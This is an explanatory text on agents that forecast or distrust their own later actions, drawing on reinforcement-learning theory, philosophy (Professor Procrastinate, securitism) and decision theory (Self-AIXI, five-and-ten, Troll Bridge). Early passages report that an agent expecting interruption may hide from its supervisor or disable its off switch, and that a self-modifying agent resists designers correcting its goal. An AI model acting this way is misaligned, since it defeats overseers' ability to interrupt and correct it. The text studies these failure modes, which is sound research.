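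Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extend this comparison to other causes of a mismatch between the policy an agent learns and the actions it carries out, including physical damage and a supervisor who steps in. They prove that any solution to the equations behind Q-learning is the best policy for a world without such modifications, even if the agent's actions were modified during training. SARSA, in its usual form, evaluates the actions that are carried out. Jan Leike and colleagues had found the same difference in earlier experiments and attributed it to SARSA learning the value of the policy it follows, while Q-learning learns the value of the best one. Langlois and Everitt show that this explanation isn't sufficient, because a version of SARSA that draws the next action from the intended policy, before any modification, also ends up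 ignoring modifications.

Designers sometimes want an agent that doesn't foresee modifications. An agent that expects a supervisor to interrupt it has a reason to hide from the supervisor or disable the off switch. Langlois and Everitt recommend algorithms that ignore modifications for this case, but note that these algorithms won't learn to avoid damaging themselves.

### Agents that can rewrite themselves

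An agent can also change its later behaviour deliberately. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, study agents whose every action has two parts, a move in the world and a choice of the policy or goal they will have at the next step. The goal is a utility function, which scores each step between 0 and 1. They compare three ways of valuing such an action:

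- A hedonistic value function judges each later step by the goal the agent will have then.
- An ignorant value function judges later steps by the present goal and assumes that the present policy will choose all later actions, even if the agent has just replaced it.
- A realistic value function also uses the present goal, but assumes that the newly chosen policy will select the later actions.

Their example is a chess program that discovers a bug in its text interface. It can submit a certain string as its move to replace its goal of winning with one that gives every situation a score of 1. The switch takes effect from the next step. Suppose the program now scores 0.5 per step on average, would score 0.05 by the old goal if it stopped caring about chess, and γ is 0.9.

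| Value function | Goal that judges later steps | Policy assumed for later steps | Value of keeping the goal | Value of switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | the later one | the present one | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | the present one | the present one | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | the present one | the later one | 5 | 0.95 |

The hedonistic agent switches, since nothing can score higher than 1 at every step. Its definition assumes that the present policy stays in use, but Everitt and colleagues point out that it would switch even if it predicted its later policy correctly. It fails because it judges the future by the wrong goal. The ignorant agent has the right goal but is indifferent to switching, so it may damage itself by accident. Like the robot in the radioactive room, it expects good behaviour from a policy that may no longer be running.

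Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent will make only harmless changes to itself if its initial policy is optimal under the realistic value function. If a new policy would act worse after some possible percept, installing it lowers the agent's expected score, because the agent gives every percept a nonzero probability. The guarantee covers only the histories that the agent's behaviour can produce, so a new policy may still be terrible in situations the agent never reaches.

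This foresight also has drawbacks. A realistic agent resists designers who want to correct a badly specified goal. It may also remove its own exploration, since random moves usually lower its expected score. If the cliff walker could do this, it would then take the edge route safely, but it would lose a safeguard against getting stuck with a wrong model of the world.

The proof assumes that the agent knows what each modification will do, so its forecast of its later policy is exact and any distrust it has is warranted. Everitt and colleagues say the next step for the theory is to cover agents that have to learn what modifications do. Such an agent can get this wrong, and may turn down a harmless change to itself or accept a damaging one.

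### What each error costs

Wyeth sees an inherent trade-off. Sequential planning would remove the sink-or-swim agent's self-doubt, but would leave it unable to reason about corruption of its actions. An agent that can foresee real lapses can also predict lapses that won't happen, because to learn that it sinks in cold water, it must assign some probability to sinking beforehand. That probability lowers its estimate of the value of jumping, even if the water turns out to be harmless.

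Hardened AIXI avoids only part of the problem. It never doubts that it will choose to swim, but it must allow that cold water could make it sink even after it chooses to swim. If it wrongly thinks this is likely, it stays ashore, like the swimmer that feared a current, and planning further ahead can't help.

An agent can often allow for a small chance of its own failure with little loss. The robot needed a weight of only 0.01 on frequent accidents to recognise the danger after two of them. If a swimmer's forecast includes a 0.01 chance of sinking and drowning is worth 0, it values jumping at 0.99. Staying is worth 0.5, so it jumps. If drowning is worth −99, the same chance of sinking reduces the value of jumping to 0, so the swimmer stays.

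The two errors can be compared by looking at one agent that always jumps and another that always stays. Let q be the chance that the agent really swims after jumping. With arriving worth 1 and staying worth 0.5, each agent loses the following amounts compared with the better choice:

| Real chance of swimming (q) | Drowning worth 0: always jumps | Drowning worth 0: always stays | Drowning worth −9: always jumps | Drowning worth −9: always stays |
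|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 | 5.5 | 0 |

An agent that trusts itself too little loses at most 0.5 per crossing, the difference between arriving and staying, while one that trusts itself too much can lose the difference between staying and drowning, which is 0.5 in the first case and 9.5 in the second. In the second case, even a small actual chance of a lapse justifies staying ashore. But an agent that would always have swum loses another 0.5 each time it refuses. After eleven refusals it has lost 5.5, which in the second case is also the average loss from one jump by an agent that swims only 40 per cent of the time.

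## Whether to act on a forecast of one's own choices

Philosophers have argued for half a century about whether people should take their own future failings into account when they decide what to do. Their standard example has the same structure as the swimmer's problem, except that the forecast of failure is correct.

### Professor Procrastinate

A professor is invited to review a book. He is the best person for the job, so the best outcome is that he accepts and writes the review. But if he accepted, he would keep putting the review off and never write it. The book would go unreviewed, which is the worst outcome. If he declines, someone less suitable will review it.

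```
decline ....................... 0.5
accept ---- write ............. 1
       \--- put it off ........ 0
```

Holly Goldman devised the first version of the case in 1978. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter used Professor Procrastinate in a 1986 paper, and *On the Dynamics of Professor Procrastinate* (Chung 2019) retells the story with the book review. The numbers here come from the swimmer example. Only his own choice would stop Procrastinate from writing the review.

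Actualists conclude that he ought to decline:

1. The value of an option is the value of what would in fact happen if the agent took it, including what the agent would freely do later.
2. If Procrastinate accepted, he would not write the review, so accepting is worth 0.
3. Declining is worth 0.5.
4. He ought to take the more valuable option, so he ought to decline.

Possibilists conclude that he ought to accept:

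1. An agent ought to carry out the best series of acts that she can perform over her life.
2. Procrastinate can accept and then write, and no other series is as good.
3. Anyone who ought to do two things ought to do each of them.
4. He ought to accept and write, so he ought to accept.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019), actualists and possibilists disagree about which of the acts Procrastinate is able to do count as options for him now, even if they agree about everything he is able to do. A sequential planner reasons like a possibilist, since it bases the value of accepting on the best thing it could do next. A one-step planner with an accurate self-model reaches the actualist's verdict.

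### The case against each view

Critics object that actualism lets people escape obligations by having a bad character. Suppose a murderer will kill ten people tomorrow if he kills nobody today, but will kill nobody tomorrow if he kills one person today. Actualism implies that he ought to kill one person today, even though he could easily refrain from killing on both days.

Jackson and Pargetter's version of actualism softens this result. In a passage that *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009) quotes, they separate how to value options from which options to compare. If we compare only what the murderer might do today, he ought to kill one person, but if we compare what he might do over both days, he ought to kill nobody. Likewise, Procrastinate ought to decline, and he also ought to accept and write.

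Procrastinate can't both decline and write, but *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) quotes Jackson and Pargetter's argument that he can still do everything he ought to do. They argue that he ought to decline only because he would not write if he accepted. If he did accept and write, that reason would not hold, so he would have had no obligation to decline. But this defence requires them to say that he ought to accept and write, while denying that he ought to accept.

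Possibilism is harder to defend when the stakes are high. In Goldman's version of the case, Procrastinate's comments would help a graduate student on the job market. Suppose accepting the review and then not writing it would ruin the student's life, and Procrastinate would fail to write it whatever he intended today. Possibilism still implies that he ought to accept. Possibilists reply that he has an unconditional obligation to accept and write, and a conditional obligation to decline if he isn't going to write.

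They give a similar answer to the objection that a friend who knew Procrastinate well would tell him to decline. Fred Feldman compares the friend to someone dealing with a child who always does the opposite of what he is told. If hundreds of lives depend on the child turning right, we should tell him to turn left, even though he ought to turn right.

Christopher Woodard tests the two views on a choice that affects only the person making it. Smith is afraid of flying. It would be best for her to buy a plane ticket and board the plane, but if she bought the ticket, she would not board. Woodard finds it hard to believe that this is irrelevant to whether she should buy one. He concludes that we should be actualists about moral choices too. Michael Zimmerman replies that moral and prudential choices are alike because both depend on what the agent controls, and Smith controls whether she boards.

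Possibilism also gives an agent too little reason to guard against its own lapses. Andy can either play video games or read the philosopher Peter Singer tonight, and he can give his spare money to charity tomorrow. The two evenings would be equally good if he then gave the money, but he will give it only if he reads Singer first. Possibilism still permits him to play games, because playing and then giving is one of the best series of acts open to him. A sequential planner would also be indifferent between the two evenings.

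### What the agent can settle now

Doug Portmore proposed an intermediate view, securitism, in 2011. According to securitism, an agent ought to follow the best course of action that is securable for her. A course is securable if she could now form an intention that, together with attitudes she could reasonably hold, would lead her to carry it out.

Whether Procrastinate ought to accept then depends on why he wouldn't write the review. Suppose he would write it if he decided today to accept and write it, and would fail only because he would accept intending to break his word. Accepting and writing is then securable, so he ought to accept. If he would put the review off no matter what he decided today, he ought to decline.

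Critics reply that securitism still excuses anyone whose character is so bad that they wouldn't keep any intention they formed now. Securitists answer that an agent has to treat a later self she can't influence as she would treat another person, taking its behaviour as given. Timmerman describes a "hybrid" view with two kinds of "ought". In the practical sense, which allows for an agent's shortcomings, she sometimes ought to do something wrong now to prevent herself from doing something worse later.

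The three views differ on the swimmer that would stop at the raft partway across. It could reach the other island, but it would in fact settle for the raft, which is worth slightly less than staying ashore. An actualist would tell it to stay and a possibilist would tell it to jump. For a securitist, the answer depends on whether it could correct its self-model before it jumps. If it could, it would swim past the raft, so the crossing is securable. If it has to evaluate the raft with the old self-model, it will take the raft whatever it intended on shore.

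### When the forecast is false

All these arguments assume that Procrastinate would not write the review. PhilPapers' *Actualism and possibilism in ethics* lists a true forecast of this kind as one of the three features that define such cases. If he instead expects to put the review off but would in fact write it, actualists and possibilists agree that he ought to accept. Securitists agree too, because he could decide today to accept and write. Likewise, none of these views recommends that the sink-or-swim agent stay ashore.

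This is a judgment about what philosophers call objective obligation, which depends on all the relevant facts, including those the agent doesn't know. Subjective obligation depends on the agent's own view of the situation, which can mean either what she believes or what her evidence supports. These differ when her forecast is unfounded.

Suppose Procrastinate has accepted ten reviews over the years and written only one, but has since lost the habit of putting things off and hasn't noticed the change. His forecast that he won't write the next review is false, but his evidence supports it. By the threshold rule, he should decline if his evidence gives less than a 0.5 chance that he will write. An actualist who goes by the evidence would therefore tell him to decline. Declining would be reasonable given his evidence, but it would be a mistake because he would have written the review.

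Suppose instead that Procrastinate has written every review he ever accepted, and expects not to write this one only because he is gloomy about himself. His evidence doesn't support that forecast, so an actualist who goes by the evidence would tell him to accept. Only an actualist who goes by his actual beliefs would still tell him to decline. A possibilist's advice depends on what Procrastinate can do, which his forecast of what he will freely choose doesn't change.

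| Forecast that he won't write | Actualism, by the facts | Actualism, by his evidence | Actualism, by his beliefs | Possibilism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and supported | decline | decline | decline | accept |
| False but supported | accept | decline | decline | accept |
| False and unsupported | accept | accept | decline | accept |

A one-step planner follows the column for beliefs, because it acts on its self-model whether or not it has good grounds for that model. The sink-or-swim agent seems to belong in the bottom row, because it has no record of sinking and its doubt comes from the weights it started with. It could have learned that it would swim by working out what its own decision rule selects in the water. This is a reply to the objection that a Bayesian agent needs starting weights and that these were as reasonable as any others.

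### Naive, sophisticated and resolute swimmers

Economists have studied a related problem, in which an agent's preferences change as a reward comes closer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) gives the example of someone who always plans to save for retirement but prefers one more small indulgence whenever the time to save arrives. The economist Robert Strotz described the problem in 1955, and the philosopher Edward McClennen defended a response to it in 1990.

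The swimmer that divided each reward by one plus the reward's delay in steps had this problem at the sandbank. Suppose the swimmer can also get an immediate reward of 0.14 by staying ashore.

```
stay ............................ 0.14 at once
jump ---- stop at sandbank ...... 0.5 after three steps
     \--- swim on ............... 0.8 after four steps
```

On the shore, the swimmer values stopping at 0.125 and swimming on at 0.16, so it would most like to jump and swim on. Once it reaches the sandbank, it would rather stop.

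A naive agent ignores that its preferences will change. It jumps in because it intends to swim past the sandbank, but makes a new plan when it gets there and stops. By the preferences it had on the shore, this is the worst of the three outcomes.

A sophisticated agent takes the change into account. Collins describes the method in *Sophisticated present bias*. The agent works out what it will prefer at the last choice, then does the same for each earlier choice, back to the present. The swimmer finds that it would stop at the sandbank, so jumping is worth 0.125. This is less than 0.14, so it stays ashore.

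A resolute agent, the kind McClennen defends, adopts the plan that looks best from the shore and keeps to it. At the sandbank it swims on even though stopping has become more attractive, so it gets the outcome worth 0.16 as judged from the shore.

None of these agents, as usually defined, distrusts itself by mistake. Le Yaouanq defines sophisticated agents as predicting their future choices exactly, and naive agents as systematically underestimating how often they will depart from their plans. An agent that mistakenly distrusts itself plans as a sophisticated agent does, but it makes the opposite error to a naive agent and overestimates how often it will depart from its plans.

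A swimmer with the willpower to keep to its plan can still have this problem if it doesn't know it has that willpower. If it is certain that it will stop at the sandbank, it stays ashore, as the sophisticated swimmer does. If it gives itself a probability p of swimming on, it values jumping at 0.125 + 0.035p and jumps only if p is above about 0.43.

| Agent | What it expects to do at the sandbank | What it would do there | First action | Value obtained, judged from the shore |
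|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | swim on | stop | jump | 0.125 |
| Sophisticated | stop | stop | stay | 0.14 |
| Resolute | swim on | swim on | jump | 0.16 |
| Resolute, with mistaken self-distrust | stop | swim on | stay | 0.14 |

The sophisticated and the self-distrusting swimmers both stay ashore and get the same reward. An observer who saw only this couldn't tell which one had made a mistake, but could find out by pushing each of them into the water.

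An agent can avoid the error by working backwards, as Collins describes, if it knows what it will want later and how it will choose. An agent with a constant discount factor that reasoned this way would be a sequential planner. An agent with the same discount factor can still mistakenly distrust its future self if it forecasts its choices in another way, such as from a mixture over policies, or if it wrongly expects its tastes to change.

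People may seldom plan around their own lapses. In an experiment on people with changing preferences, *Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?* classified most subjects as naive or resolute, with slightly more naive than resolute, and very few as sophisticated. The small number of sophisticated subjects suggests that excessive self-distrust was also uncommon, although none of the three categories was specifically for it.

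### Predicting a choice while making it

Some philosophers hold that an agent can't sensibly predict a choice it is in the middle of making. If they are right, it should have no forecast of that choice to act on. Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, defends a strong version of this view, on which an agent should assign no probability to taking any particular option while it is choosing between them.

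Wolfgang Spohn argued in 1977 that a person deciding what to do has no use for probabilities of her own acts. She compares what each act would lead to and how much she would like the result, without considering how likely she is to take the act, and then takes the one she likes best.

The one-step planner's formula supports his view about the present action, since it uses the self-model only for later actions. If the swimmer's forecast probability of jumping now fell from 0.9 to 0.1 and its forecasts for later actions stayed the same, the swimmer would make the same choice.

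Levi also argues from betting. Suppose the swimmer is already in the water and prefers swimming to sinking. Someone offers it a ticket that pays 1 if it swims. The swimmer can buy the ticket and then swim, so it will pay any price up to 1. If its probability for an event is the highest price it would pay for such a ticket, it must be certain that it will swim. Sinking is then no longer a serious possibility, so only one option remains and principles of rational choice have nothing to rule out. Levi avoids this result by denying that an agent should have probabilities for its present options, at least probabilities it could use to calculate expected values.

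In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Alan Hájek rejects this argument's assumption that probabilities are linked to betting prices. He is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but if he stood to win a million dollars by doing so, he would lie awake worrying and his confidence would drop. The bet changes the probability of the event, and a bet on one's own choice can do the same.

He also denies that a rational person must be certain that she will choose rationally. She may have evidence that she sometimes doesn't, and even if she is certain that she will make the best choice, she may still need time to work out what it is. Being certain that she won't do something also doesn't make her unable to do it.

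Hájek disagrees with Spohn and points to theories that use an agent's probabilities for her own choices. Brian Skyrms, for example, describes deliberation as a process in which the agent repeatedly raises the probability of options that look better than her present mixture of inclinations, until one is almost certain. Hájek adds that we seem to make such forecasts all the time. Someone choosing between two jobs can become more likely to take one when the dean raises its salary by $10,000, even before she has finished deciding.

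Part of the dispute may be about words. *Ramsey and Joyce on deliberation and prediction* (2018) argues that the two sides often use terms such as "intention", "prediction" and "belief" differently, and that they agree more than they seem to.

Levi and Hájek agree that an agent can assign probabilities to her later choices. Levi restricts his thesis to options that the agent is deliberating about and controls, and readily allows her to assign probabilities to her actions in other cases. Hájek observes that even someone who is certain she is rational now may doubt that she will stay rational.

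The thesis is therefore of little help to the swimmer, which makes its mistake on the shore, where swimming is still a later choice.

A defender of the swimmer could treat jumping and swimming across as a single choice, so that no forecast of swimming is needed. But Levi counts something as an option only if the agent fully believes that choosing it will bring it about, which rules out the crossing for a swimmer that doubts it will swim, even if its doubt is mistaken. Securitism requires only that an intention formed now would in fact have the right effect, so a securitist could treat the crossing as a single option whether or not the swimmer believes it will succeed.

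Jennie Louise discusses an argument based on the nature of agency. Someone who deliberates assumes that she can act on her reasons, while someone who predicts her own behaviour seems to treat herself as an object moved by outside causes. Hájek replies that we predict other people's choices without denying that they are agents. *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) still finds a tension, because an agent should see a choice as hers to make but is also responsible for managing her tendencies to procrastinate or lose her temper, which requires predicting when she will do so.

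### Resolving against the evidence

In his 2015 book *Evidence and agency*, Berislav Marušić asks what we should believe when we resolve to do something difficult that people in our position often fail to do, such as giving up smoking. He argues that if the action is important to us, we can rationally believe we will do it even though the evidence suggests we might not.

Marušić and Schwenkler, in *Agency and Evidence*, explain how such a belief could be reasonable. They imagine someone considering a marathon that assigns places by lottery. She can only estimate her chance of getting a place, but if she gets one, running is up to her. In their view, a belief about something that is up to us can rest on our reasons for doing it, and we don't have to match it to the evidence in the usual way, because its purpose is to help make itself true.

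A more cautious person might resolve only to try. Marušić answers this in terms of promises in *Promising to Try* (2015). A promise to try also goes against the evidence if trying includes resisting temptation, and it commits the person to too little if it doesn't.

Marušić would therefore let Procrastinate accept the review without first estimating whether he will write it, provided that writing it matters enough to him and he resolves to do it. If his forecast of failure was mistaken, accepting gets him the best outcome. But his resolve may not hold. If people like him who make the same resolution write the review 40 per cent of the time, accepting is worth 0.4 on average, less than the 0.5 he would get by declining. Marušić and Schwenkler accept that such evidence still has some weight. Procrastinate may rationally conclude that he will write the review, but he can't know it.

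The argument is also limited to what is up to the agent, which matters for machines that can malfunction. In the 3:AM interview *Evidence, agency and bad faith*, Marušić distinguishes promising something difficult from promising something impossible, because what is impossible isn't up to us. The robot in the radioactive room can't resolve to keep its memory intact, so it has to rely on its evidence about how often radiation will change its actions.

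The swimmer faces neither kind of obstacle. It would need no resolve in the water, because its decision rule would select swimming.

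## What considering an action tells the agent about itself

The swimmer's self-model is a mixture of policies, and each action the swimmer takes changes the weights. When the swimmer estimates the value of jumping, it can predict its behaviour in the water using either the weights it has on the shore or the weights it would have after jumping.

Decision theorists disagree about a similar choice. Causal decision theory ranks an action by how good its effects would be. Evidential decision theory ranks it by how good an outcome the agent should expect, given that it takes the action, and so also counts what the action reveals about facts already settled, such as what kind of agent is acting.

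### Two ways to weigh the policies

On the causal reading, the agent averages the action-values Q^π(h, a) of the policies in its mixture, using its present weights:

$$Q_{\text{causal}}(h,a)=\sum_{\pi}\omega(\pi\mid h)\,Q^{\pi}(h,a)$$

On the evidential reading, it first updates the weights by Bayes' rule, as if it had already taken the action:

$$Q_{\text{evidential}}(h,a)=\sum_{\pi}\omega(\pi\mid ha)\,Q^{\pi}(h,a)$$

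The two readings agreed for the gardener because her "diligent" and "careless" hypotheses made sowing equally likely. They disagree if a diligent gardener sows with probability 0.9 and a careless one with probability 0.3. On the causal reading, each hypothesis keeps its weight of 0.5 and sowing is still worth 0.34, so she sells the seed for 0.4. On the evidential reading, sowing would raise the weight on "diligent" to 0.5 × 0.9 / 0.6 = 0.75. Sowing is then worth 0.46, so she sows.

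On either reading, the gardener updates the weights in her self-model on actions she has already taken, so she would update them if she sowed. The causal gardener therefore values sowing using weights she would revise as soon as she had sown.

Catt and colleagues use both readings in their paper on Self-AIXI. Their rule for updating the policy weights and their recursive formula for values both count every action as evidence. But their equation for Self-AIXI's action-value uses the weights from before the action. Wyeth calls the paper inconsistent on this point. He thinks they meant to update on the action, and he does so himself. Wyeth and colleagues also adopt the evidential reading in their definition of Self-AIXI. They describe the weights in the original equation as incorrect, and note that using them would turn Self-AIXI into a kind of one-step causal decision theorist.

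The slip matters for the convergence proof by Catt and colleagues, which starts from the claim that the best action-value at a history is at least the value of following the self-model from that history. In the gardener's case, following the self-model is worth 0.437. The best evidential action-value, 0.46, satisfies this claim, but the best causal one, 0.4, is too low.

### Two forecasts that confirm themselves

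The gardener benefited from treating her own action as evidence, but doing the same can trap the swimmer. This example and its numbers don't come from any of these papers. Arriving is worth 1, staying 0.5 and drowning 0. The swimmer gives 0.99 weight to being a local optimiser, which always takes the action with the highest action-value, and 0.01 to being a sinker, which jumps in and then sinks. It is in fact a local optimiser.

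The optimiser's action on the shore depends on the value of jumping. On the evidential reading, that value depends on how likely the optimiser is to jump. The only way to solve this is to assume an answer and check whether the calculation confirms it.

Suppose the optimiser stays ashore. Then it jumps with probability 0, and the weight on being an optimiser after a jump is

$$\frac{0.99\times 0}{0.99\times 0+0.01\times 1}=0$$

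Conditional on jumping, the swimmer is sure that it is a sinker. It values jumping at 0 and stays, which confirms the assumption.

Now suppose the optimiser jumps. Both hypotheses then predict the jump, so jumping doesn't change their weights. The swimmer values jumping at 0.99 and jumps, which confirms this assumption too.

In the first of these self-consistent states, the swimmer distrusts itself by mistake, since it would swim if it were in the water. Yet it correctly predicts that it will stay, with probability 0.99. This accurate forecast causes the mistaken distrust, because the swimmer knows that an optimiser would stay and so takes a jump as proof that it isn't an optimiser.

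Being more confident that it is an optimiser wouldn't help the swimmer. Even with a weight of 0.999999 on that hypothesis, it would be certain of sinking after a jump, and a weight of exactly 1 would make the calculation divide 0 by 0.

Wyeth raises a related question about an agent that reads its own source code and becomes certain of what it will do. He notes that his agent can never divide by zero, because its universal mixture gives every finite history a nonzero probability, but he leaves open what happens when an action's probability gets very close to zero. In the swimmer's case, the action's value then depends only on the hypotheses under which it is still possible, however unlikely they were at the start. For the same reason, an agent that gives its real policy a large prior weight may still not behave well. Wyeth later acknowledged this gap in his own theorem about self-trust.

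### A small chance of jumping anyway

Suppose the optimiser, while otherwise staying ashore, has a probability t of jumping at random. A jump no longer proves that the swimmer is a sinker, and its forecast of sinking becomes

$$P(\text{sink}\mid\text{jump})=\frac{0.01}{0.01+0.99\,t}$$

| Chance of a random jump (t) | Forecast of sinking after a jump | Value of jumping | Preferred action |
|---|---|---|---|
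| 0 | 1 | 0 | stay |
| 0.001 | 0.91 | 0.09 | stay |
| 0.0101 | 0.50 | 0.50 | either |
| 0.02 | 0.34 | 0.66 | jump |

With t = 0.001, most jumps would still come from sinkers, so the bad state remains self-consistent. With t = 0.02, the swimmer prefers to jump. This contradicts the assumption that an optimiser normally stays, so only the good state remains. The threshold is t = 1/99. If the optimiser can randomise between equally good actions, jumping with exactly this probability is a third self-consistent state. It is unstable because a slightly higher chance of jumping would make jumping the better action.

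In general, let w be the weight on being an optimiser and p\* the forecast of swimming that makes jumping as good as staying. The bad state disappears when

$$t>\frac{1-w}{w}\cdot\frac{p^{*}}{1-p^{*}}$$

Greater self-confidence now lowers the chance needed, so at w = 0.999999 just over one in a million is enough. Higher stakes raise it. If drowning is worth −9, then p\* is 0.95 and the swimmer with w = 0.99 needs a chance of about 0.19.

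*A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) proposes building such a chance into Self-AIXI through ε-greedy exploration, in which the agent occasionally moves at random, as the cliff walker did. In his analysis of corrupted actions, Wyeth similarly assumes that every action has a fixed minimum chance of occurring. He admits to "smuggling in a free exploration rate" to avoid an informal version of division by zero.

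An agent that explores on the shore normally explores in the water too. If it picks at random between its two options on 4 per cent of its moves, t is 0.02, but it also sinks by accident on 2 per cent of its crossings, which lowers the value of jumping only from 0.66 to 0.65. But when drowning is worth −9, no rate of random moves removes the bad state. A higher rate makes a jump weaker evidence of being a sinker but also makes accidental sinking more likely, so the forecast of swimming never rises above about 0.82, and the swimmer needs 0.95 to jump.

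### The causal reading on longer crossings

The causal reading removes the bad state without any random jumps. While considering jumping, the swimmer keeps its weight of 0.99 on being an optimiser, and an optimiser in the water would swim. Jumping is therefore worth 0.99 whatever the optimiser does on the shore, so it jumps.

This solution doesn't extend to longer crossings. Suppose that after jumping, the swimmer reaches a raft, where it can stop for a value of 0.45 or continue and then choose whether to swim the last stretch or sink. The sinker jumps, passes the raft and then sinks.

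Assume again that the optimiser stays ashore. At the raft, the swimmer's self-model would have learned from the jump. Since only a sinker would have jumped, the swimmer would be certain that it was one, value swimming on at 0, and take the raft. From the shore, jumping is then worth 0.99 × 0.45, or about 0.45, so the swimmer stays and the bad state is self-consistent again. The swimmer's estimate on the shore is now correct, but only because at the raft it would wrongly expect to sink if it swam on.

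| Problem | Weights used | Value of jumping if the optimiser would stay | Value of jumping if the optimiser would cross | Self-consistent choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No raft | evidential | 0 | 0.99 | stay or jump |
| No raft | causal | 0.99 | 0.99 | jump |
| Raft | evidential | 0 | 0.99 | stay or jump |
| Raft | causal | 0.45 | 0.99 | stay or jump |
| Raft | never updated | 0.99 | 0.99 | jump |

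As the last row shows, the agent could avoid this problem by never updating its self-model on its own actions, but then it couldn't learn from its conduct. The robot in the radioactive room discovered that it tipped over drums by updating on what it had done. With fixed weights, it would have kept entering the room.

The causal reading can also make an agent overrate itself. Suppose the swimmer gives weight 0.9 to a policy that stays ashore but would swim all the way if it found itself in the water, and 0.1 to being a sinker. On the causal reading, jumping is worth 0.9, so the swimmer jumps. At the raft, only the sinker hypothesis is left, because the other policy would never have jumped. The swimmer takes the raft and gets 0.45, less than the 0.5 available on the shore. On the evidential reading, it would have foreseen this loss of confidence and stayed ashore. The earlier result that a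 one-step planner can't overrate what it will achieve therefore holds only on the evidential reading.

Meulemans and colleagues favour evidential reasoning for a different reason: an agent's action can be evidence about other agents. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, an agent plays once against an exact copy of itself. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. A causal reasoner treats the probability that its copy cooperates as fixed. Whatever that probability is, defecting is worth 1 more on average than cooperating, so the causal reasoner defects. An evidential reasoner expects its copy to make the same choice it does, so it compares 2 for cooperating with 1 for defecting and cooperates.

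Their agent keeps a single mixture over universes, so they describe it as acting as if its actions decided which universe it lives in. They prove that if the prior treats the agent and its surroundings as independent, their one-step planner behaves like one that keeps separate mixtures for the two, as Self-AIXI does. Such an agent gains nothing from evidence about copies, but it can still fall into the swimmer's bad state.

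### The five-and-ten problem

An agent can also reject a better action when no later choice is involved. In the five-and-ten problem, which Demski and Garrabrant use to show why it is hard for an agent to reason about itself, an agent can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill and cares only about money. If it knows that it will take the five, the probability of taking the ten is zero, and its expected reward from taking the ten is undefined:

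$$P(\text{reward}\mid\text{ten})=\frac{P(\text{reward and ten})}{P(\text{ten})}=\frac{0}{0}$$

An agent that reasons by proof can have a worse problem than an undefined answer. Suppose it proves "if I take the ten, I get nothing" and therefore takes the five. In ordinary logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its first half is false, so the statement it acted on was true because it didn't take the ten. Löb's theorem, a result about systems that reason about their own proofs, shows that such an agent can find this proof. Demski and Garrabrant stress that the agent can't correct the error by learning or thinking more.

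The swimmer's bad state has the same circular form. The agent rejects an action because of what it believes would follow, and the belief survives because the agent rejects the action. But random choices, however rare, would correct an agent that estimates rewards from conditional probabilities. If it took the ten once in a million times, it would get ten dollars each time it did, so its estimate would be exact. The swimmer needs more than a minimal chance of jumping, because sinkers also jump and its own random jumps have to outweigh theirs.

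### Troll Bridge

*Troll Bridge*, which credits its results to Sam Eisenstat, presents a harder version of the problem that an agent can face when it reasons about its own logic. The agent wants to cross a bridge guarded by a troll, who blows up the bridge if the agent crosses for a bad reason, such as faulty logic. Crossing safely is worth 10, an explosion is worth −10, and not crossing is worth 0.

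In the probabilistic version, the agent normally takes the action with the higher expected value and stays off the bridge if there is a tie. It is certain of everything its logic proves. It also follows a "chicken rule": if it ever gives an action a probability of zero, it takes that action. The rule keeps a consistent agent from becoming certain of its own choice, which is meant to prevent the trouble in the five-and-ten problem. The troll counts crossing because of the chicken rule as a bad reason. The agent can then reason as follows:

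1. Suppose there is a proof that crossing brings −10, and the agent crosses anyway.
2. The agent would have expected −10 from crossing and 0 from staying, so it can't have crossed because crossing looked better.
3. It must have crossed because of the chicken rule, so the troll blows up the bridge and crossing does bring −10.
4. A proof that crossing brings −10 would therefore make it true, and Löb's theorem turns this into an actual proof that crossing brings −10.

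The agent is now certain that the bridge would explode, so it never crosses. If it gave a fixed probability of 0.01 to crossing for a bad reason, crossing would be worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8. But the agent doesn't weigh the risk this way, and *Troll Bridge* points out that it would refuse to cross even if the explosion were worth −0.000001 instead of −10. Likewise, the swimmer in its bad state stays on the shore however slightly it prefers that to sinking.

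*Troll Bridge* compares this reasoning to the smoking lesion, a standard objection to evidential decision theory in which a lesion causes both cancer and a desire to smoke, but smoking is harmless. An evidential agent refuses to smoke because smoking would be a sign of the lesion. Similarly, the Troll Bridge agent treats crossing as a sign that its logic is unsound, and the swimmer treats jumping as a sign that it is a sinker. The swimmer's case differs from the lesion in that staying ashore would save a sinker from drowning. The swimmer's error is to infer from jumping that it is a sinker.

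A comment below the post applies the point to chess. A player considering a surprising move shouldn't conclude that it is poor on the grounds that only a bad player would make it and a bad player would also play the rest of the game badly. Otherwise, she might avoid a move only because it looks insane, when it looks insane only because she avoids it. Her reasoning would be close to the swimmer's, because the harm she predicts comes from her own later moves.

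Random exploration solves the swimmer's problem if it is frequent enough, but it doesn't help the agent at the bridge, because the troll also counts a random crossing as a bad reason and blows up the bridge. *Troll Bridge* claims that even a learning agent with a long record of safe crossings would stop once it found the proof. A simple reinforcement learner that does no logical reasoning would keep crossing if its initial estimate of the value of crossing were high enough. The swimmer is more like this learner, because it has two self-consistent states and can end up on either side of the water.

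These cases don't show that agents should give up evidential reasoning. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021) defends it with a betting argument. If an agent's estimate of what would happen if it acted differs from its estimate conditional on acting, someone can offer it bets that it will accept and that together guarantee it a loss. But the essay also calls Troll Bridge a real problem and says that evidential agents behave foolishly there. Dropping the chicken rule isn't a simple fix, because according to *Troll Bridge* it would bring back the false proofs of the five-and-ten problem, which are far more common.

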